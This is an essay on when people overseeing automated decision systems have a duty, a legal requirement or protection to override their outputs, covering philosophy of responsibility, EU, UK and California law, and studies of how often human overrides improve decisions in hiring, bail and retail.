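This may be right about the clinic, but most employers and welfare agencies have people who could check a dismissal or a claim, and often days in which to do it. Matthias counts supervision as impossible for economic reasons as well as in principle, but an employer that finds review too expensive has made a choice, and someone can answer for it. The responsibility gap is a serious objection where nobody could have known the machine was wrong or acted in time, but it is a reason to restore the power to override where people gave up control they could have kept.

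#### "Ought" implies "can"

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. England's teachers had no duty to override Ofqual's grading algorithm in 2020 because they had no means of doing so. Taken alone, this principle would let an organization remove its managers' duty to override a system by removing their ability to do it.

The duty to keep the ability to intervene means that people can be responsible for an outcome they could no longer prevent. A drunk driver may be unable to steer safely by the time of the crash, but is responsible for it because they chose to drink when they knew they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to pilots. Before flying, a pilot should check, or have someone else check, that the aircraft's systems will let them do what they may have to do. A pilot who neglects this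 and later cannot avoid a collision may be responsible for it.

If the pilot was not at fault, responsibility may lie with the designers or inspectors. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. Boeing made them harder for 737 MAX pilots by leaving MCAS out of their manuals.

Baum and colleagues give the example of a research leader who lets an AI agent handle their email. The agent deals with dozens of messages an hour and sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. The leader could not have stopped that message without giving up the benefit of using the agent. Baum and colleagues argue that the leader must answer for the mistake, even if it was not the leader's fault, because the leader could have taken precautions earlier. Answering for it means owing the people affected an explanation, which is less than deserving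 blame.

Premise 3 therefore needs a slight revision, to the claim that nobody can properly answer for what they never had a chance to change or prevent. This version is easier to defend, but it supports a weaker conclusion, since a role-holder might satisfy it by setting good rules in advance.

People's sense of responsibility also seems to depend on having a choice. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. When they had no meaningful choice, they felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. This suggests that a reviewer with only nominal power may not feel that the decisions are theirs, though it does not settle who is responsible.

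#### The more accurate system

If software makes better decisions than its reviewer, a duty to override it may seem likely to make decisions worse. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out the argument that when an authority is reliably more accurate than you are, you should adopt its answer as it stands, because mixing in your own judgment risks lowering your accuracy.

Suppose the software is right in 95 of 100 cases and the reviewer, working alone, is right in 85. If the reviewer overrides the software whenever they disagree, the final decisions are the reviewer's own, and errors rise from 5 to 15. Overrides reduce errors only if the reviewer can identify the disagreements in which the software is more likely than the reviewer to be wrong.

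Lange rejects complete obedience because even a very accurate system can miss something that its user knows. He proposes deferring to a reliable system by default, but withholding deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

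This is a good answer to the argument from accuracy, though it is demanding. Reviewers often cannot see which factors a system used, and Lange thinks few current systems easily meet the standards for such deference. The argument also covers only part of a manager's decision. Software may correctly predict that a worker will miss next month's target, but the prediction cannot settle whether the employer may or should dismiss the worker for it.

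### Meaningful human control

In the debate about autonomous weapons, governments and campaigners were calling for "meaningful human control" but had no detailed theory of what it was. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven held that having a person in the loop is not enough, and proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on them, so that its behavior would change if those reasons or facts did. Software that tells wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background fails this requirement. It may have labeled every photograph correctly so far, but it would call a husky in the snow a wolf.

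The system, in this sense, includes the people who work with the software. If warehouse software counts a conveyor breakdown as slow work, an attentive manager can override it, so that the system as a whole responds to the breakdown. An override can supply the tracking that the software lacks.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. It is not enough for two people to understand one of these each. In a warehouse, nobody would meet the condition if the engineers knew that scanner faults distort the rates but regarded dismissals as the managers' business, while the managers accepted responsibility for dismissals but believed the rates were reliable.

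A person can have meaningful control without approving each action. A military commander, for example, may have it through decisions made before a weapon is launched, provided the commander understands the weapon and uses it only where it will behave as intended. The repaired premise also supports this weaker conclusion, so the argument does not require a person to be able to override every output of every system. Individual overrides are most needed where rules set in advance cannot account for the relevant facts, as often happens with dismissals and benefit claims.

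Human control over a system does not make its decisions good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it. An employer whose software enforces a cruel target as intended might also have meaningful control over that software.

### Two older legal rules

Long before the current statutes on AI, English law limited how far people in certain positions could commit themselves to a decision in advance. One such limit, which applies to public officials, appears in *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Minister of Technology* (1970), a judgment of the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Lawyers often cite the case as *British Oxygen v Board of Trade*, with the date 1971 from the law reports.

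A 1966 statute provided that the Board of Trade "may" make grants to businesses for new equipment, usually at 20% of the cost. The Board made a rule of refusing grants for items costing less than £25. British Oxygen had bought more than £4 million worth of gas cylinders at about £20 each, so at the usual rate about £800,000 was at stake. The company argued that the Board could not reject the cylinders solely because of their individual price.

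The company lost on this point. Lord Reid noted that nobody had argued that "may" meant "shall", so the Board had the power to pay but no duty to do so. An authority with many similar applications could adopt a policy precise enough to call a rule, provided it was "always willing to listen to anyone with something new to say". The officials had met this condition by listening to British Oxygen.

By this standard, an agency may use software that applies the same threshold to everyone, but it may not refuse to hear why a case is different. CLIC's *Fetter of discretion*, a guide to Hong Kong law, describes the fault as a policy that automatically determines the outcome whatever the facts. The case summary *British Oxygen Co Ltd v Board of Trade* quotes a stronger judicial statement, that an authority must "keep open the possibility of not applying that policy" where the circumstances warrant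 it. An agency whose staff cannot depart from a score would struggle to meet that requirement.

The other limit applies to company directors. Section 173 of the UK's *Companies Act 2006* requires a director to "exercise independent judgment". According to the Act's official notes, directors must not subordinate their powers to the will of others or restrict their own future discretion. There are exceptions for agreements the company has properly entered into and arrangements its constitution authorizes. RPC's *Oscars 2026*, a law firm's guide to directors' duties, explains that directors may rely on advice if they judge for themselves whether to follow it.

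A board could therefore study a software forecast before buying a company. If the directors bound themselves to buy whichever company the software ranked first, they would probably breach the duty unless an exception applied. The comparison with software is an inference, since the notes refer to the will of others.

Neither rule directly covers a warehouse manager at a private company, who is neither a public official nor a director. But both show that a duty to keep an open mind is compatible with firm policies and expert advice. This duty is close to the duties of ability and attention, but the rules give a reviewer little help in deciding when to depart from an output.

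### Grounds for overriding

The clearest ground for a duty to override is an unlawful output. Suppose the law protects a worker's medical leave, but the software counts the leave as idle time and produces a dismissal notice. Neither the employer's instructions nor the accuracy of the absence record can justify delivering the notice. Line managers are seldom lawyers, so one who only suspects that a notice is unlawful should hold it and ask someone who knows. The organization must therefore provide a way to hold notices and someone to ask.

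**A decisive fact that the system lacks.** The fact must be missing from the system's data and important enough to change the result, as in the example of the broken scanner. This matches Lange's condition about new evidence and Lord Reid's willingness to hear something new. If an applicant charms a hiring manager at an interview, the manager has information that the software lacks, but it may be a poor guide to how well the applicant would do the job. A useful check is whether the manager would let the same fact change the result for any other applicant.

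If an agency tested its fraud software only on people with regular wages, a high score is very weak evidence against a fisherman who earns most of his income in two months. The caseworker has a duty to set the score aside and decide his claim on other evidence, which may still point to fraud. Every case is unusual in some way, so caseworkers need to know which groups the agency tested to recognize when a score is unreliable.

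**Grave or irreversible harm.** Severity does not show that an output is wrong. A correct diagnosis of a fatal disease is still correct. What severity changes is how much doubt a reviewer needs before intervening. Let p be the probability that the output is wrong, L the harm of letting a wrong output stand, and C the harm of blocking a correct one. Blocking the output causes less expected harm when

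p × L > (1 − p) × C, or equivalently p > C / (C + L).

If the two harms are equal, the reviewer needs to think the output is more likely wrong than right. If letting a wrong output stand would be nine times as harmful as overriding a correct one, a 10% chance of error is enough. Few reviewers can put numbers on these quantities, but the formula explains why a short delay is often the right response. Waiting a week before stopping someone's housing benefit costs the agency little if the decision was correct, and may save the person's home if it was wrong.

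Sometimes wrongly overriding a system and wrongly following it are both grave errors. If software warns that a child is in danger at home, dismissing a correct warning could be fatal, while acting on a false one could separate a family. The severity of these errors is a reason to investigate quickly, but it does not favor an override.

### Hard cases

A manager receives a notice for a worker who really was slow. The scanner worked, the policy is lawful, and the software applied it as intended, but the manager thinks the target is unjust because it wears people out. None of the four grounds clearly applies, and the manager objects to the rule, which affects every worker in the building.

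The manager should therefore press for a change to the rule. IMD's contributors describe middle managers as an organization's conscience, because they see what its policies do to people. If the policy lets managers show leniency, the manager may also cancel the notice, but has no duty to. If the injustice is severe enough, the manager may have to refuse to deliver any such notices. Refusing openly is better than cancelling notices under a false reason, because false records hide the problem from the people who could change the target.

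An experienced caseworker may feel that a claim is false but be unable to say why. The feeling may come from real skill, or only from a reaction to the claimant's accent. It is a good reason to look for evidence. If the caseworker finds none and the software has a strong record on similar claims, the feeling alone doesn't justify an override.

The last case is a manager who cancels a notice to help a friend. If the friend was just slow, the manager has misused the power, however carefully they read the notice. But if a conveyor broke down during the friend's shift, the cancellation is correct, and reversing it because of the manager's motive would punish the friend for a mechanical fault. The manager still did wrong by delivering notices to other workers who had been at the same conveyor. An auditor could discover this favoritism only by comparing the friend's notice with those the manager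 let through.

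## Laws and professional rules that require or protect an override

Almost no law requires a manager to override a wrong output. Most laws on automated decisions instead require the organization to appoint someone who can override and to let that person make a real decision, and a few also forbid punishing that person for overriding. A manager who knowingly delivers a faulty dismissal notice may therefore put the employer in breach of a statute without personally breaking one. The clearest exceptions are the rules for licensed occupations, which are decades older than the laws on AI.

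### Authority that belongs to a person

Under US aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the aircraft's operation and is "the final authority" on it. In an emergency requiring immediate action, the pilot may break any general flight rule as far as the emergency requires. The Federal Aviation Administration can then ask for a written report.

The regulation's grant of authority over the whole aircraft includes the autopilot, although the text does not mention software. It also makes the pilot personally responsible, so a pilot who lets a malfunctioning autopilot fly the aircraft into danger cannot shift all the responsibility to the airline that bought it. International standards give captains similar authority. The captain of Lion Air Flight 610 therefore had the right to overrule MCAS, but he lacked the knowledge he needed to do so.

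The US nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows the company that holds a plant's license to depart from its license conditions or technical specifications, the limits within which it must run the plant, in an emergency. The departure must be immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, with no obvious action within the limits that would protect people adequately. Paragraph (y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure beforehand, so an executive without that license cannot order it alone. At a plant that has shut down permanently, a certified fuel handler may approve it instead. The company must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour.

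Both rules use the word "may", so they permit a departure in an emergency but don't require one. The duty to depart comes from the responsibility for safety that goes with the license. Both rules concern departures from written rules, not software outputs, but the problem is similar to the one in the British Oxygen case, because an answer fixed in advance may not fit the case at hand. The regulators address this by letting a qualified person act at once and account for it afterwards.

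Line managers are not licensed and have no comparable professional rules that require or protect an override. An employer that lets them override software can also withdraw that power, as was partly proposed in Amazon's planning documents. Newer laws therefore regulate the employer.

### Duties to appoint someone who can override

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that builds a "high-risk" system and the organization that uses it. High-risk systems include software for hiring, promoting, dismissing and monitoring workers, and for deciding who receives public benefits. Article 14 requires the builder to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" an output and to halt the system with a stop button or something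 similar. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

These words cover much of what Sterz and colleagues say an overseer needs. Authority contributes to causal power, and competence and training contribute to knowledge. The Act does not define "support", so it is unclear whether a clinic that allows three minutes per scan would breach the Act if a correction takes ten. Article 14 also requires builders to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but the trial with AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. Neither article obliges the overseer to override the system in any particular case.

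The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, and *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives the new dates. The rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by then stays exempt unless someone substantially modifies it, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer that buys hiring software in 2027 could therefore use it for years without any duty under the Act to appoint an overseer.

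The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), is more explicit about overrides. It covers companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that organize paid work through an app, and its rules on automated systems protect self-employed workers as well as employees. Article 10(2) requires platforms to provide enough staff to oversee automated decisions and to give them the authority they need, "including for overriding automated decisions". At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how these decisions affect workers. If it finds that some have infringed workers' rights, it must take the steps necessary to prevent further infringements, which can mean changing or abandoning the system.

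Article 10(5) requires a human to make the most serious decisions, including those to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. Some evidence suggests that this person would find errors to correct. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. The survey relies on workers' own accounts from outside the EU, so it is only a rough guide to how often European platforms make such errors.

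Article 10(5) requires a human being to make the decision but doesn't specify how carefully, so someone who confirms hundreds of suspensions an hour would satisfy it. The requirement will have little effect unless courts read it together with Article 10(2), so that the person deciding also needs competence and authority.

Only four member states put the directive into national law by the December 2, 2026 deadline, Stawiska (2026) reported the next day in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*. On December 1, Simet and Bacciarelli listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*, tags alongside the other three. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft.

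On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice can fine states that don't, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay over a whistleblower directive. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their state has turned it into national law. Someone who reviews account suspensions for a platform in Berlin cannot yet enforce Article 10 against the platform.

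### Human involvement that counts

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied directly throughout the EU since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract with the person, but the organization must then at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

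Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organization might try to avoid it by having someone press a button. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an organization cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to contract with someone. A score can therefore count as the decision even if a bank employee signs the letter.

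#### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for making fully automated decisions about drivers. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber's software suspended accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. The authority found that the software also closed accounts permanently over persistently low ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

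Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, noting that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers whom the software suspended temporarily, who also lost their income from Uber during the suspension.

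If the regulators are right that nobody intervened, this was an easy case. It does not settle how much a reviewer has to do. The appeal might help settle that, because a court that considers Uber's claim about permanent deactivations may have to examine what Uber's reviewers did.

#### The Dutch test

The Dutch authority has also published advice on what makes a reviewer's involvement meaningful. In the consultation version, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), the main requirement is that reviewers can consider everything relevant, including facts the algorithm never received. If they cannot, the decision may still count as solely automated. In one example, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in later than colleagues. A reviewer might quickly notice that the worker had a dentist's appointment.

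In another example, an intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favor too often. The reviewers may see all the evidence and have the formal authority to approve a claim, but the instruction weakens that authority in practice. The document also covers workload, timing and the order in which reviewers see information. It acknowledges that people have biases too, and that contacting someone for more details can burden them.

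*Better decision-making with AI* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) announced the finished guidance in July. The guidance is practical advice, and the consultation version warned against using it as a checklist, so it is more useful for designing a review than for proving that an employer broke the law.

#### Britain's weaker rule

The UK has moved in the opposite direction. On February 5, 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with new Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Inside Privacy quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, as calling the result "a right of challenge with safeguards".

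The Act no longer generally forbids solely automated decisions, which it defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement". Data protection law therefore usually allows a British employer to dismiss someone by automated decision alone, provided that the employer informs the worker, hears their side, and offers human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter rules apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, and unfair dismissal law still applies.

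In practice, this means the worker has to appeal the decision, possibly after losing the job, instead of a reviewer overriding it. Under the stricter EU rule, a person should usually examine the case before the dismissal takes effect.

Employers who want to stay outside the British rules need a genuine human reviewer. According to the legal publisher Chambers, this person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. The ICO released its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), for consultation in March 2026. An ICO draft impact assessment (2026) cites evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

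#### California's privacy rules

California's privacy regulator has written a more precise test. Its regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 1, 2027, recognize human involvement only if the reviewer does three things:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- analyzes the output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

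The Cigna doctors would have failed the second part of this test, whatever their authority.

The test does not require a business to have such a reviewer. A business without one must give people notice and, with some exceptions, let them opt out of the automated decision. One exception applies if the business lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. None of these rules apply to a business with a qualifying reviewer, so businesses have a reason to claim that their reviewers qualify. Affected workers can seldom see whether they do.

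### California's ban on outputs that nobody can corroborate

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is the law that comes closest to requiring an override. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. According to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, it would be the first such law in the United States.

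Under the final text of *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on one, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", the employer may not use it for that decision.

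The last rule gives the reviewer unusual power. If a warehouse manager concludes that a broken scanner produced a misleading rate, the company may not dismiss the worker because of that rate, even if a more senior manager wants to. It could still act on other evidence of poor work. However, the duty remains with the employer, and the Act sets no penalty for a manager who corroborates carelessly.

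Under the EU's AI Act, if a system identifies someone remotely, for instance by matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control where it would be disproportionate.

#### What the final text left out

An earlier version of SB 947, analyzed in June in the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), required reviewers to "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information. The final text is less demanding and lets them corroborate a decision with the same data the system used.

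A review that only compares the dismissal notice with the scan log has a serious weakness. If a faulty scanner missed a third of the items a worker handled, the two records will still agree. The reviewer will have confirmed that the software's arithmetic was correct, but not that the worker was slow. To check that, the reviewer would need other evidence, such as the scanner's fault log or the number of packages that left the worker's station.

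The law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) tells employers that a manager or HR officer will need to review evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. This advice is sensible but goes beyond the statute, which lists these only as things that supporting information "may include".

Legislators also narrowed the bill in other ways between June and September:

- The June version covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts. The final duties apply to the discipline and dismissal of employees, so an app driver who works as a contractor has no protection.
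- Workers could have obtained a copy of the data behind a decision, going back 12 months. Now they can request only a "meaningful, objective description" of it.
- Workers lost the right to sue on their own behalf. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law.

A union can also waive the law in a collective agreement, but only if the agreement does so explicitly and includes its own protection from algorithmic management.

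The rule on proof partly makes up for these changes. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the law. The Act does not define "primarily", so employers will probably argue that their managers gave more weight to other things. They will need evidence of this, most obviously a record of what the reviewer examined. Without this rule, a dismissed worker's case would depend on documents that only the employer has.

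The committee's analysis describes a system that dismissed a software developer in California because of an error in its data and cut off the developer's access to the office and workstation, all without human intervention. The developer missed three weeks of paid work before the company resolved the problem. SB 947 is meant to prevent such cases and would require someone to corroborate the dismissal first, but a reviewer who looked only at the erroneous data might still approve it.

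### Protection for the person who overrides

Article 10(2) of the European Union's Platform Work Directive protects the people who oversee automated decisions from dismissal, disciplinary measures and "other adverse treatment" for exercising their functions.

The directive does not require reviewers to be right to receive this protection. This matters because reviewers who face punishment for every mistaken override have a reason to accept doubtful outputs. The protection probably would not cover a reviewer who reinstates a friend's account as a favor, because that is not part of the oversight function. National laws and courts will have to decide the cases in between, such as that of a reviewer who is honest but careless.

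SB 947 is less clear. It forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights under the Act, complain of a violation or help with enforcement, but it does not mention reviewers. A manager demoted for refusing to corroborate a dismissal could argue that the refusal helped enforce the law, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

#### Clinicians in California

California addressed clinicians' authority separately from their protection, and enacted a law only on authority. Governor Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains that the law requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed clinicians retain independent professional judgment when AI informs a patient's care. The law also bars AI from independently performing work that state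 law reserves for license holders.

On the day SB 947 became law, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation for overriding AI recommendations. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), he objected that the bill would require the Labor Commissioner to decide questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise. The veto message did not discuss a separate clause on liability when a clinician fails to override.

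The objection has some force. If a hospital disciplines a nurse who ignored an AI warning about sepsis, and says the reason was poor care, someone may have to judge the care to decide whether the discipline was retaliation. But that is a reason to have a body with clinical expertise decide the medical questions, not to leave the nurse unprotected. A California hospital must take steps to preserve its clinicians' judgment, but neither law specifically protects clinicians if the hospital punishes them for using it. Other laws on retaliation may still help in some cases.

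#### The federal bill

The *Right to Override Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would require health care employers to let professionals promptly override an AI output whenever they judge this appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Employers would also have to train staff in when and how to override, and set up a committee on the technology with at least as many non-managers as managers.

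The bill defines retaliation broadly, so an employer could not respond to a permitted override with a dismissal, a worse schedule or a poor performance review. It would also protect professionals who decide on coverage for health insurers, including doctors in the position of those at Cigna.

It also suggests a partial answer to Newsom's objection. The bill's test is whether the professional, acting within their scope of practice, judged the override appropriate. A Department of Labor investigator could often determine that without deciding whether the judgment was medically correct, though the dispute over the nurse would still be difficult if the hospital denied acting because of the override.

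Another, more doubtful provision would bar employers from sharing data on how often an identifiable professional departs from the system's outputs, except in certain situations such as a malpractice case. This would make it harder for a hospital to pressure doctors by ranking them on their override rates, but it could also hide a doctor who keeps rejecting correct warnings. The bill does allow employers to review how well the system itself performs.

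The bill is not law. It will lapse if the US Congress doesn't pass it before the current two-year term ends on January 3, 2027, and its supporters would then have to reintroduce it.

### Cost and penalties

Business groups opposed SB 947 mainly because of its cost. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment in June that the bill would impose "significant compliance burdens" and that any misstep would bring costly litigation, even for the smallest employers. The coalition accepted that unfair dismissals based solely on automated tools were a legitimate concern, but argued that the bill was not tailored to them. It also warned that the bill would discourage companies from developing tools that could reduce bias. After the governor signed the bill, Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*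 (2026) reported that the Chamber objected to compliance costs and potential penalties.

The complaint about litigation was stronger in June, when the bill would still have let workers sue. The complaint about tailoring has more merit. The union federation that sponsored the bill cited a 2025 survey by the job site ResumeBuilder, in which 60% of managers said they used AI for important decisions about workers. A fifth of those, or about 12% of all managers surveyed, let it decide without human input. Most of the others who used AI said a person was already involved, so the law may mostly give them more paperwork. But an online survey cannot show how thorough that involvement was, and SB 947 requires corroboration only where the employer relied primarily on the software.

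The penalties vary enormously:

| Law | Who pays | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organization that controls the data | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The builder or the deployer | Generally up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 947 | The employer | $500 per violation |
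| Right to Override Act (bill), ban on retaliation | The health care employer | Up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations |

Orrick notes that Europe's 2026 amendment extended some relief to medium-sized companies, including tailored caps on penalties. California's penalty of $500 per violation does not vary with company size. If a company dismissed 300 workers (the number Amazon dismissed at its Baltimore warehouse) without corroboration, and each dismissal counted as one violation, the penalty would be $150,000. A court could add punitive damages and legal fees, which might well exceed the penalty.

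Whether the penalty deters a large employer depends on how likely the state is to enforce it. Suppose that corroborating one dismissal takes a manager an hour and costs the company $50. Skipping this step saves $50 but risks a $500 penalty, so leaving aside damages and legal fees, it is cheaper whenever the chance of a penalty is below 10%. This example also weakens the objection about cost, because an hour of a manager's time is a small expense compared with the loss of someone's job.

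## When an override improves a decision and when it makes it worse

A law that requires human review protects people only if reviewers correct more decisions than they make worse. In studies of hiring, bail, retail and child welfare, reviewers often made more decisions worse than they corrected.

### The decision rule

For ordinary harms as well as grave ones, a reviewer should override an output when the probability that it is wrong, times the harm of leaving it, exceeds the probability that it is right, times the harm of reversing it. A mistaken override replaces a correct output with a wrong one.

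An organization can use the same reasoning to decide whether to have a reviewer. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, applies it to fault detection. The method requires knowing how often the human and the machine each miss a real fault or raise a false alarm, how serious each kind of mistake is, and how common faults are. How common faults are is easy to overlook, but it can determine whether the organization should have a reviewer.

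Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and gets 300 wrong. A reviewer corrects 180 of the errors (60%) but wrongly reverses 485 of the 9,700 correct decisions (5%).

| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| System errors left uncorrected | 300 | 120 |
| Mistaken overrides | 0 | 485 |
| Total errors | 300 | 605 |
| Total harm, if an uncorrected error does five times the harm of a mistaken override | 1,500 | 1,085 |

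This reviewer catches most of the errors and leaves 95% of the correct decisions alone, yet adds 305 errors overall. Because correct decisions outnumber wrong ones by 32 to 1, even a small rate of mistaken overrides produces a large number of them. If the two kinds of error are equally harmful, the reviewer breaks even when overriding about 1.9% of the correct decisions (180 ÷ 9,700).

Uncorrected errors and mistaken overrides often do unequal harm. A wrongly dismissed worker loses a job, while a company that cancels a justified notice may have a few more weeks of slow work. In the example, review reduces total harm if an uncorrected error does more than 2.7 times the harm of a mistaken override (485 ÷ 180). At five times the harm, review reduces the total by more than a quarter, even though it doubles the number of errors.

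### How often reviewers are right

Mistaken overrides are hard to count because nobody sees what would have happened if the reviewer had left the output alone. The best way to find out is to ignore some overrides at random.

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha, two business school professors, tested the effect of overrides with a US retailer of car parts. The company's algorithm flagged products that sold too poorly to keep in a store, and its merchants, the head-office buyers who choose the stock, rejected more than half of these recommendations. In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the company followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable.

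*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied managers who overruled a hiring test at 15 firms. The jobs were low-skilled service work, similar to data entry or call handling. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and the firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire anyone they chose. Hiring with the test increased job tenure by about 25%, so the ratings contained useful information.

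Managers made an exception when they hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Hoffman and colleagues found that, within the same location, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires tended to stay 6% to 7% less time. This matters to employers whose median worker stays for 99 days and spends the first several weeks in paid training.

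The managers were not part of an experiment, so there could be innocent explanations. A manager might have hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had turned the job down, and the records did not show job offers. But the result held when the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires. Managers also sometimes passed over green or yellow applicants for a red one, then hired them in a later month. The greens stayed roughly 14% longer than the reds chosen first, and the yellows stayed roughly 12% longer. Greens who were passed over for a yellow and hired later stayed only 4% longer than the yellows, and that estimate was uncertain.

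Exceptions brought no noticeable gain in output per hour at the firms that measured it, so faster work does not seem to have made up for shorter stays. This is good evidence that these managers overruled the test too often. It may not apply to managers who work alongside the people they hire. The managers at these firms generally did not, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

#### Bail judges

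Judges have more training and make more serious decisions, but most of those in one large US city did no better. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

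A judge may override an algorithm only because they think more people should go free, and such an override is not evidence of how well the judge predicts. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but they could estimate it from the records of more lenient judges because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

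The overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The other 10%, only about six judges, beat the algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, treats the finding on what made them better as suggestive because the sample was small.

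#### Stock and sales forecasts

In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, Choi, Forker and colleagues describe another study of a car-parts retailer. A model recommended which parts each store should stock, and managers overrode 48% of its recommendations in the product category studied. The managers made the right choice in 53% of all decisions. In about 10% they failed to override the model when doing so might have helped, and in 38% they overrode it when they probably should not have.

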